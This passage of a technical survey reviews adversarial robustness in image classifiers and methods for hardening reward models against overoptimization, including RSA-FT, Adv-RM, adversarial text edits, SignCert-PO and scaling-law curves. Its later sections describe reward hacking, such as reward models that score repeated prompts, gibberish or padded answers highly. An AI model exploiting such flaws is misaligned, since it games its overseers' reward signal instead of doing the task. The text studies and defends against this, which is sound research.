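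Training now chooses the weights of total length 1 that give the highest average margin. The product of the label and the feature averages 0.9 for the strong feature and 0.1 for each weak one. Without an attacker, the best weights are proportional to these averages. The attacker subtracts ε from each average, and a feature gets no weight if the result is zero or less.

| Radius ε | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | Length of the gradient's weak part |
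|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.024 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.023 | 0.92 |
| 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without an attacker, the gradient lies almost entirely in the weak features, so an algorithm that followed it would make 1,600 tiny changes. With an attacker at ε = 0.2, the algorithm would change only the strong feature.

Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for a standard training loss. At this radius, an ordinary linear classifier is right more than 99 per cent of the time without an attack and less than 1 per cent with one, while an adversarially trained classifier is right 95 per cent of the time in both cases. In this problem, any classifier that is 99 per cent accurate without an attack is at most 19 per cent accurate with one.

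The weak features help predict the label, but adversarial training discards them because an attacker can reverse them with small changes to the input. It keeps the strong feature, although that feature is wrong one time in 20.

### Images made by climbing a classifier

Tsipras and colleagues also plotted the gradient of the loss for each pixel of real images, and found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks were much closer to what a person would point to in the picture. They suggest this is because people don't notice tiny changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore such changes relies on features more like the ones people use. Researchers now call the effect perceptually aligned gradients.

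In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used these gradients to make pictures. They fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class, drew a blurry random image from it, and changed the image by PGD to raise the classifier's score for that class. The pictures looked realistic and varied, although the classifier had never been trained to generate images and was only 45 per cent accurate on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs and turned sketches into natural-looking pictures.

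These images scored better than those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, on one automatic measure of quality and worse on another. Their Inception Score, which is high when another classifier recognizes the pictures confidently and they cover many classes, was 259, against 233 for BigGAN. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, was 36.0, against 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too. The Inception Score thus rated the images too highly because the classifier it relies on shared some of the errors of the one used to generate them.

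Randomized smoothing can also produce such gradients. It averages a network's score over noisy copies of an image, much as Soft DDPG averages over nearby actions. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) trained a network on noisy images, without adversarial examples, and estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies. Following the gradient to raise the smoothed score produced images that resembled the target class, while doing the same with an ordinary network's score mostly added grain.

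With a noise standard deviation of 1, the ascent tended to produce one coherent object, while with 0.25 it scattered parts of the object over the image. Even at the middle setting, the pictures often made no sense as a whole. One "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. Each local change looked right, but the classifier's score did little to discourage adding more.

### Why the gradient stays near the data manifold

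Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose that both methods work by making the classifier less sensitive to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes along it. They call this off-manifold robustness and measure it with random noise u. Let u_off be the part of the noise perpendicular to the manifold. The measure is

ρ = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))².

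For very small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is about ∇f · u. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the average square of this is σ²‖∇f‖². With u_off, only the perpendicular part of the gradient counts, so

ρ = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖².

Off-manifold robustness therefore means that the gradient points along the manifold. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the evaluator's gradient at the origin is (1, 2) and the manifold is the line a₂ = 0, so ρ = 4/5. Reducing ρ to zero would leave only the gradient's component along that line, which is the correct direction.

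It is less obvious why robust training should lower ρ, because neither the attack nor the random noise uses the manifold's location. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the data. A penalty on the squared gradient splits into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Training can reduce the perpendicular part without fitting the labels worse, because that part doesn't affect the classifier's output on any training image, whereas reducing the part along the manifold worsens the fit.

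A linear fit makes the argument concrete. Suppose the data call for a slope of 1 along the manifold, and the perpendicular slope starts at 2. Training minimizes

(w_on − 1)² + λ(w_on² + w_off²)

by 1,000 steps of gradient descent with step size 0.1.

| Penalty λ | Slope along the manifold | Perpendicular slope | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

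The weakest penalty barely reduces the false slope in the time available. The middle one removes it with little harm, and the strongest removes it but also flattens the real slope.

Srinivas and colleagues found a similar sequence in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They estimated the directions of the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little or no regularization, the classifiers were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than to changes of the same size along it. More regularization steadily lowered off-manifold sensitivity, while sensitivity along the manifold at first stayed about the same. Beyond some point, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply as well. A gradient penalty and randomized smoothing both produced this pattern.

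To measure how meaningful the gradients were, they needed something to compare them with. They used the score of a diffusion model,

∇ log p(x|y),

which is the direction that makes an image x more probable as an example of class y. The diffusion model supplies it as the difference between the denoised and the noisy image, divided by the noise variance. A perceptual metric, LPIPS, then rated how similar the classifier's gradient and this score look. The similarity rose with regularization, peaked, and declined.

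They distinguish three regimes on this basis. Weakly robust classifiers are accurate, but their gradients look like noise. Bayes-aligned classifiers, named after the Bayes-optimal classifier (the best possible one given full knowledge of how the data arise), are accurate and have meaningful gradients. Excessively robust classifiers are inaccurate, and their gradients are no longer meaningful. The linear fit doesn't reproduce this loss of meaning, since its strongest penalty shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. In a real network, the penalty may remove subtle features before strong ones, as the attacker did in the problem with 1,600 weak features, and that would change the gradient's direction.

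Srinivas and colleagues say that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. Their comparison also has a gap. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(y|x) + ∇ log p(x).

The first term on the right corresponds to the classifier's task. The second term is the direction that makes an image more realistic, whatever the image shows. A classifier's gradient can therefore resemble the diffusion model's score partly because it points towards realistic images in general, not because it identifies the class well.

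### Training for meaningful gradients directly

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse. They trained classifiers to have meaningful gradients, without showing them any perturbed images, and then attacked them. Their loss is

classification loss + λ × sum over classes c of (1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g(x, c))),

where g(x, c) is the direction in which image x ought to change to look more like class c. The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so this loss corrects direction alone.

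The researchers had to supply g themselves. One version points from x to an arbitrary picture of class c. A better-justified version is the diffusion model's score for the class minus its score for images in general, which equals ∇ log p(c|x) by the formula above. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The attack could move an image by a total distance of up to 0.5.

| Training | ResNet-18, no attack | ResNet-18, attacked | Vision transformer, no attack | Vision transformer, attacked |
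|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.9 |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 78.1 | 15.5 |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 85.8 | 61.0 |
| Adversarial | 86.8 | 60.8 | 72.8 | 43.0 |

Aligned gradients thus produced most of the robustness of adversarial training on one architecture and more than adversarial training did on the other. A larger λ gave both more meaningful gradients and more robustness. However, the target in the second row, "towards one particular photograph", is not the most meaningful way to turn a dog into a ship, yet it raised ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0 to 46.6 per cent. That target varies very smoothly with x, so some of the robustness may come from a smooth gradient, whether or not it means anything to people.

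### Guiding a diffusion model

Classifier guidance steers a diffusion model by adding the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the requested class, multiplied by a guidance strength, at each denoising step. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, doubted that an ordinary classifier's gradient is suitable for this, citing a proof that such gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting the classifier's loss or accuracy. Adversarial training constrains the gradient, because the gradient determines the attack and the attack determines the loss.

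They trained a robust classifier on images at every noise level that occurs during generation. The attack had a radius of 0.5 and up to seven steps, and stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Without this early stopping, an attack on an already noisy image could overwhelm the classifier early in training. They then generated 50,000 ImageNet pictures with each method.

| Measure | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
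|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision (share of generated images that lie among real ones) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall (share of real images that lie among generated ones) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Nearly all of the improvement in FID came from using a classifier at all. Making the classifier robust further improved the realism of individual images but reduced variety across images. Guidance strength may explain part of this effect, because stronger guidance generally increases realism and reduces variety. The strength was 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one, the best setting found for each.

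People tended to prefer images made with the robust classifier to those made with the ordinary one, though the two differ little in FID. Kawar and colleagues showed people 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same class and the same random noise, and asked which image was more realistic and better matched the description. Among those who made a choice, most preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5 per cent of pairs and the ordinary one's in 31.5 per cent. The gap was narrower in individual answers, where 40.4 per cent favoured the robust classifier, 32.4 per cent favoured the ordinary one and the rest were undecided.

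### Robust CLIP

CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into comparable vectors (embeddings), can score how well an image fits any description, not only a class label. In *CLIPAG* (2023), adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP's image network made its gradients meaningful too, and gradient ascent on the score then produced images from text without a separate generator. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) extended adversarial fine-tuning to the text network, after which direct optimization recovered a text from its embedding more accurately.

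Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compared robust CLIP models with human judgments. On the NIGHTS dataset, people decide which of two images is more similar to a third. One standard CLIP model agreed with them 85.1 per cent of the time, and its adversarially fine-tuned version 91.1 per cent. An attack that changed each color value by at most 4 of 255 levels reduced agreement to zero for the standard model and 71.8 per cent for the robust one. Robustness improved agreement with people here, although the robust models lost accuracy on ordinary classification. The improvement nearly vanished when both versions were also trained on NIGHTS, with 94.8 per cent agreement for the standard model and 95.3 for the robust one.

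Croce and colleagues also started from a plain grey image and changed it until its embedding matched that of a photograph. Following the robust model's gradient reconstructed the photograph's content, while following the standard model's gradient produced only noise.

However, an evaluator doesn't have to be robust to yield natural-looking images. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) builds the image as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels and optimizes all the layers together against several CLIP models. The pictures look natural, and their mix of coarse and fine detail follows the statistics of real photographs. The method also averages over altered copies of the image, which may help, but much of the natural look comes from how the image is represented, so the pictures don't show by themselves that the CLIP models are robust.

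### From looking meaningful to tracking the objective

Ganz and colleagues judged the alignment of gradients by eye because there was no accepted measure. They point out that an image can change in countless ways that look meaningful and make it more like the target class. An evaluator's gradient may therefore follow a meaningful direction that does not serve the intended objective.

The two-dimensional example needs only one more component to show this. Let a₁ be the content of a picture, a₂ its color saturation and a₃ a pattern of pixel noise. The intended objective is best at (1, 0, 0):

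J = a₁ − (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)/2.

Realistic pictures vary in content and saturation, but not in a₃. Suppose the people who labelled them had a weakness for strong colors, and the evaluator has learned

Q̂ = J + 2a₂ + 5a₃.

| Evaluator | Cosine with the true gradient at the start | Highest J on the path | J where ascent ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.18 | 0.02 | −14 |
| Off-manifold slope removed | 0.45 | 0.10 | −1.5 |
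| Off-manifold slope and label bias removed | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Removing the off-manifold slope improves the ascent path and stops the image from filling with noise. But ascent still ends with a worse image than it started with, oversaturated in a way that looks like a deliberate style.

Adversarial training cannot remove the bias in the second row, because it teaches the network to give a slightly altered image the same label as the original, whether or not that label was right. A small attack also cannot undo a large visible feature. If stronger colors shift each color value by 0.1, the shift is more than six times the radius of 4/255 that Croce and colleagues used. In the problem with 1,600 weak features, the strong feature could even be saturation, and the weak ones could be the many subtle signs of a good picture. Adversarial training would then discard those signs and keep the saturation.

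The theory of Srinivas and colleagues has the same limit. They divide each image into a signal and a distractor, such as the background in pictures of cats and dogs, and prove that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies entirely in the signal. But they define a distractor as a part of the image that is statistically independent of the label. If the cats in a dataset are indoors more often than the dogs, the background is part of the signal. When they added a letter "A" to pictures of digits, independently of the digit, a robust network was relatively insensitive to noise on the letter, as the theory predicts. If the letter had been correlated with particular digits, the best classifier would have used it.

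Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras so that its gradient would turn one animal into the other. In one version, the classifier relied on the background instead of the animal, which made its gradient useless for this purpose. They expect richer datasets to solve the problem, and a dataset showing both animals in the same surroundings would do so. The remedy in this case is better labels or data rather than more robustness.

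Robust CLIP models can inherit biases from another network. The fine-tuning method that Croce and colleagues favor uses no labels and minimizes

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²,

where φ_orig(x) is the original model's embedding of the clean image and φ is the new model. If the original places saturated photographs closer to the word "beautiful", the robust copy learns to do so for every perturbed version as well.

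Agreement with people on one question doesn't guarantee agreement on another. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) therefore compares models with people on several kinds of task, including judgments of similarity, answers under uncertainty and which image features they use. In Croce and colleagues' results, further training on the NIGHTS judgments raised one robust model's agreement with people about similarity from 90.6 to 95.3 per cent. But when the same model detected pornographic images by finding the most similar labelled picture, that training lowered its accuracy from 92.2 to 85.0 per cent on pornographic images and from 88.6 to 78.4 per cent on harmless ones.

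Kawar and colleagues' survey comes closest to testing the intended objective, because they asked people about realism and fit to the description instead of inspecting gradients. The results favor the robust classifier, but the survey covered only one guidance strength and used a diffusion model that kept the images realistic throughout. Where the ordinary classifier did better, its images mostly had better lighting, saturation and focus.

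## Hardened reward models for image and text generators

Kawar and colleagues trained a classifier adversarially before using its gradient to guide an image generator. Kim and Sim consider this impractical for a reward model because robust training needs more labelled data and a larger network. Their method, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), leaves the reward model unchanged and takes its gradient at a slightly different point.

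### Scoring an image by its worst near neighbor

RSA-FT replaces the reward r(x) of an image x with the lowest reward within a small distance ρ:

r̃(x) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of r(x + δ).

Finding the exact minimum would require a search for every image, so the program takes a single step downhill:

r̃(x) ≈ r(x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖).

The generator's update then uses the reward's gradient at the shifted image. Suppose a pattern of pixel noise raises the score by one point, only within a distance of 0.005 of one image. With ρ = 0.01, the downhill step leaves that region, so the gradient no longer pushes the generator toward the noise.

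The same step does not change a steady slope. To first order, r̃ equals r − ρ‖∇r‖, so if the gradient has the same length everywhere, r̃ differs from r only by a constant. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a downhill step moves the action directly away from the false peak, but the gradient at the new point still points toward that peak, so ascent follows the same line as before.

RSA-FT also perturbs the generator's weights θ by

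ε = −ρ_w ∇_θ r/‖∇_θ r‖,

the small change that lowers the reward fastest. The program generates an image with the changed weights, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a general training method that looks for weights whose neighbors also perform well. A change in the weights can alter the image only in ways that the generator is able to produce, whereas a change in the pixels can be pure noise.

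Kim and Sim set both radii to 0.01, while Kawar and colleagues used a radius of 0.5. If Kim and Sim's image radius is the total length of the perturbation, as the formula implies, it changes each color value in a 512 by 512 pixel image by only about 0.00001 on average.

### Whether flattening reduces exploitation

To justify the method, Kim and Sim fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) and measured the reward's sharpness during training. They defined sharpness as the average drop from r(x) to r̃(x), which to first order is ρ times the length of the gradient, so it measures how steep the reward is, not how fast its slope changes. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with the images' scores from PickScore and −0.67 with those from ImageReward, two other reward models trained on human preferences.

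We would expect this if the generator were climbing steep false peaks. But all three quantities can drift during training, and steady drifts produce strong correlations even between quantities that don't affect each other.

Training on the flattened reward is the better test. Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four fine-tuning methods, which differ in the denoising steps they differentiate through. The table gives scores on the HPSv2 test prompts (HPD), first with the ordinary reward and then with the flattened one.

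| Fine-tuning method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.03 → 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.79 → 0.90 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.84 → 0.90 |

(For DRTune's final ImageReward, the main results table in the paper gives 1.452, but its text and ablation table give 0.903, the figure used here.)

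The flattened reward raised every score, including HPSv2.1, the one that training maximized. If RSA-FT only prevented exploitation, we might expect HPSv2.1 to fall or stay level while the other scores rose. The increase suggests that RSA-FT also makes training more effective. The benefits of spectral normalization for critics are ambiguous in the same way. The clearest case is AlignProp, which raised HPSv2.1 by only 1.4 points with the ordinary reward, compared with 11.4 for ReFL, so it had made little progress on the reward it was supposed to exploit. Kim and Sim did not tune the original methods, and AlignProp often differentiates through a long chain of denoising steps, which may have made its training unstable.

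Results on a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3, look more like reduced exploitation. Fine-tuning with DRTune and the ordinary reward raised HPSv2.1 from 30.48 to 31.31 but lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.33. With the flattened reward, HPSv2.1 reached 31.86 and PickScore reached 22.41, only 0.01 above its value before fine-tuning.

Perturbing the weights may have mattered more than perturbing the image. Across the perturbation radii tested on Stable Diffusion 3, image perturbations gave HPSv2.1 scores of 31.2 to 31.5, about the same as with the ordinary reward, while weight perturbations gave 31.6 to 32.0. For AlignProp on the older generator, however, either perturbation alone gave most of the improvement.

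Kim and Sim also used the Fréchet Inception Distance to measure how far the fine-tuned generators' images had moved from the original generator's. For ReFL, flattening reduced the distance from 76 to 49 even though all the scores rose. For DRTune, flattening increased it from 89 to 93, so smaller movement can't explain the improvement in general.

All these judges are also reward models, and they may share HPSv2's errors. A shared preference for saturated colors, for example, would raise the scores in every column of the table. Kim and Sim also ran a comparison with 17 human annotators, but they describe it as too small for firm conclusions and treat it only as supporting evidence.

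### Searching for answers that fool a reward model

Engineers usually train text generators using the reward model's scores, without differentiating through the reward model. Hardening a reward model for text therefore concerns which answers score well rather than the score's gradient.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find bad answers that score well. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model R₁ and a second reward model R₂, with both sets of scores rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacking model earns

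R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above the average score of ordinary answers to the prompt,

and a much lower reward otherwise. With λ = 10, an answer that R₁ scores at 1 and R₂ at −2 earns 21, while an answer that both score at 2 earns −18. The large λ is essential. With equal weights, the attack could succeed by finding good answers that R₁ merely rates higher than R₂ does, and its success rate in a controlled test fell from 93 to 16 per cent.

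The program keeps only answers on which R₁ − λR₂ is unusually high compared with ordinary answers. It pairs each one, labelled rejected, with an ordinary answer that R₁ rated above average, labelled preferred. No person checks these labels. A new reward model is trained on the original preference data plus about 1,000 of these pairs. The attack is then repeated on the new model, and after two rounds it no longer succeeded.

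To check the automatic labels, Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and showed four annotators 50 pairs of answers for each method of attack. The annotators preferred the ordinary answer to the adversarial one in 100, 83 and 79 per cent of the pairs, depending on the reward model, which suggests that some automatic labels will be wrong. One reward model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

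Adv-RM uses disagreement between reward models to find training examples, whereas Coste and colleagues penalized disagreement while training the policy. Bukharin and colleagues explain that a penalty would mostly have added noise, because the correlation between their disagreement measure and a gold reward was only −0.05 among ordinary answers. Among the attacking model's answers, it was −0.70.

They then tested the new reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to raise a reward model's score. On real preference data, performance with an ordinary reward model peaked after about 80 steps. With Adv-RM, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as it did with the ordinary reward model, as judged by other models. Adv-RM was also more stable than the mean of an ensemble, the mean minus a disagreement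 penalty, and a reward model trained to reject answers taken from unrelated prompts.

In a synthetic test, the hardened reward model improved the best gold reward only slightly. Most of the benefit was that the gold reward declined later, but slower movement towards the same errors could also delay the decline. On a standard benchmark, the hardened model was hardly more accurate than the unhardened one, scoring 84.0 per cent compared with 83.3 per cent.

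Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, probably because the pairs were too similar to one another. The two rounds also tripled the compute, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. A more basic limit is that the attack rewards only answers with a low R₂ score, so it does not reward long answers if both reward models overrate them.

The errors that an attacker finds also differ from those that ordinary training exploits. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the optimal duration, its answers were often still good, with only minor faults such as too much formatting. Fewer than 10 per cent counted as successful attacks in the synthetic test. Adv-RM trains the reward model mainly on more extreme failures, and its effect on subtle ones is indirect.

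### Edits that should not raise the score

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, started from changes to existing texts instead of searching for new ones. A random typo or an unrelated sentence should not improve an answer. If x′ is the altered version of an answer x, they add to the reward model's loss

max(0, r(x′) − r(x))².

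An alteration that raises the score by 0.5 costs 0.25, and one that lowers it costs nothing.

They apply this penalty to text altered by simple edits (such as swapping letters or duplicating words), by replacing a word fragment with one that the reward model's gradient suggests will raise the score, or by inserting an unrelated sentence. They also shift the text's embeddings (the vectors that represent its word fragments inside the network) within a small radius in the most harmful direction. Shifting embeddings is the closest of these methods to adversarial training for images, because embeddings can change continuously.

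To test the reward models, they took 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three rejected ones. They edited the rejected answers up to 512 times, trying to make them outscore the good one. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the average number of editing steps in brackets (failures count as 512 steps). In the last column, success means that an unrelated sentence raised the good answer's score.

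| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 (98) | 95 (94) | 99 (49) | 2.33 |
| Shifted embeddings | 89 (148) | 93 (123) | 98 (66) | 1.99 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74 (226) | 68 (258) | 97 (76) | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85 (163) | 92 (142) | 98 (74) | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 63 (276) | 65 (272) | 97 (83) | 0.03 |

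The reward models were best protected against the alterations used in their training. None were trained on fluent word swaps, in which another language model suggests plausible replacements, and these swaps still succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time. However, training on all four kinds of alteration raised the average number of steps the swaps took from 49 to 83.

Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, with either an ordinary reward model or one trained against all four kinds of change. They used two strengths of KL penalty, 0.01 and 0.02. Policies trained with the hardened reward models tended to have a lower KL distance per token, meaning they moved less. This was not simply because the hardened models gave smaller scores, since the training algorithm rescales the scores in each batch.

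On 1,774 prompts, a language model acting as judge slightly preferred the policies trained on the hardened reward model to those trained on the ordinary one. With the weaker penalty they won 46.3 per cent of comparisons and lost 42.6 per cent, and with the stronger penalty they won 46.1 per cent and lost 39.9 per cent. The rest were ties. The differences are statistically significant but small. With the weaker penalty, policies trained on the ordinary reward model beat the original language model in 55.5 per cent of comparisons, and the hardened reward model raised this only to 57.5 per cent.

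With the ordinary reward model, the weaker of the two penalties let the policy move further and gave better answers, so moving less along the same path would probably have made the answers worse. The hardened reward model gave better answers with less movement, which suggests that the policy took a different path. The evidence for this is limited, though, because it comes from only two penalty strengths and one judge.

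Tamber and colleagues also tried stronger adversarial training. The resulting reward model fit held-out preferences worse than the ordinary one, but policies trained on it were still preferred to those trained on the ordinary one. As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, a reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons was a poor predictor of how well it withstood optimization.

### Changing the reward model instead of the answer

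A small error in the reward model can also reverse the direction of an update. Many RLHF algorithms sample a group of answers to each prompt and compute each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage.

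A typical reward model turns an answer into a list of features h and computes the score as w·h + b, where w is the final layer's weights. With h̄ as the group's average features, answer j has the advantage

A_j = w·(h_j − h̄).

Changing w by a vector of length ε can change this by at most ε‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

Δ_j = |A_j|/‖h_j − h̄‖.

The SignCert-PO algorithm multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, which gives the advantage's worst value within that range. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1, but one has features at a distance of 2 from the average and the other at a distance of 10. Their Δ values are 0.5 and 0.1, so with ε = 0.2 the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. The policy learns to produce the more unusual answer less often, even though the reward model scores it above average.

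The algorithm chooses ε so that a set fraction of the batch, between 10 and 50 per cent, gets a negative multiplier. This goes further than ignoring doubtful answers, because it reverses the sign of their advantage. In the same example, an answer with an advantage of −0.1 and features at a distance of 2 would get an adjusted advantage of +0.3, so the policy would produce a slightly below-average answer more often.

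The calculation guarantees that every advantage with Δ_j above ε has the correct sign only if the true preference uses the same features, with weights within ε of w. If the features leave out something that people care about, such as whether a claim is true, no change to w can represent the error. Ono and colleagues checked whether Δ_j is informative beyond the final layer. In a 1-billion-parameter reward model, Δ_j had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often a sign survived random changes to all the weights. The sign also matched that of a gold reward model more often for answers with larger Δ_j.

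They trained policies on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and following instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model preferred to a reference answer. One of the other defenses penalizes disagreement within an ensemble of three smaller reward models.

| Task and policy | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Best of three other defenses | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
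| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO's advantage over ordinary RLHF was largest for the smallest policy and absent for Qwen 1.5B on summaries. On instructions, ordinary RLHF made both policies worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. Training the reward model on more preference data also narrowed the gap.

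With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO's final gold reward was higher than the best value ordinary RLHF reached at any point in training, so even perfectly timed early stopping of ordinary RLHF would not have matched it. The reward model's rankings of the policy's answers still matched the gold model's in about 60 per cent of comparisons, whereas under ordinary RLHF agreement fell towards 50 per cent, which is chance. But when Ono and colleagues cut the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with both algorithms.

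The gold model also labelled the reward model's training data, and Ono and colleagues used its judgments to choose every method's settings, which may inflate the results. They therefore used an unrelated language model, Gemma 3 27B, to judge the Pythia 1B summaries. It rated SignCert-PO's summaries above the references 43.7 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent for ordinary RLHF, and ranked all the methods in the same order as the gold model had. SignCert-PO adds almost no computing time because it reuses features that the reward model has already calculated.

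### What counts as a small change

The four methods look for the worst case in very different sets.

| Method | What can change |
|---|---|
| RSA-FT | pixels and generator weights, each within a distance of 0.01 |
| Adv-RM | the whole answer, if R₁ scores it above average and R₂ scores it low |
| Tamber and colleagues' training | a single edit, an inserted sentence, or embeddings within a small radius |
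| SignCert-PO | the reward model's final-layer weights, within a distance ε |

An error can survive adversarial training because it lies outside the set of perturbations used in training. Adversarial training with a small radius could not remove a classifier's bias towards saturated colors, and the same holds for RSA-FT. Shifting every color value of a 512 by 512 image by 0.1 moves the image almost 9,000 times as far as RSA-FT's radius.

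Suppose a text reward model gives higher scores to longer answers. Training on inserted sentences discourages padding with unrelated material, but not with relevant but unnecessary sentences. SignCert-PO reduces a padded answer's influence only if a small change to the final layer would stop the reward model from scoring it above average. Adv-RM can produce padded answers as training examples only if the second reward model gives them low scores, but a preference for length was among the errors that remained in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

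## Telling a better overoptimization curve from a slower one

A hardened evaluator can delay the decline in gold reward, raise the peak before it, or do both. The one Bukharin and colleagues built mainly delayed the decline. An experimenter needs the whole overoptimization curve to distinguish these outcomes, because the number of steps before the decline isn't enough.

### The shape of the curve

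Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. (This is a different Gao from the one who penalized the steepness of critics.) They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of these labels, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

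Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in gold reward. The measured curves followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where the constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β the strength of the decline. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error. They settled on the first one using searches through up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

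To find the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, set its derivative, α − β log d − β, to zero. This gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

At that point α − β log d* equals β, so the height of the peak is R* = βd*. With u = d/d*, the whole curve becomes

R = R* × u(1 − log u).

Curves of this form therefore differ only in height and width. The gold reward always returns to its starting value at 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

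### Stretching the curve and raising it

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 0.90, at d = 4.5. If a remedy only halves the pace, the policy has to move twice as far to reach the same gold reward. Replacing d with d/2 in the formula gives α = 0.32 and β = 0.10. Both constants change, but the peak is still 0.90, now at d = 9.0. If a remedy instead lowers β to 0.15 and leaves α at 0.5, the peak rises to 1.55.

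| Distance d | Original | Half the pace | β cut to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 1.23 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.53 |
| 18 | −1.41 | 0.54 | 1.20 |

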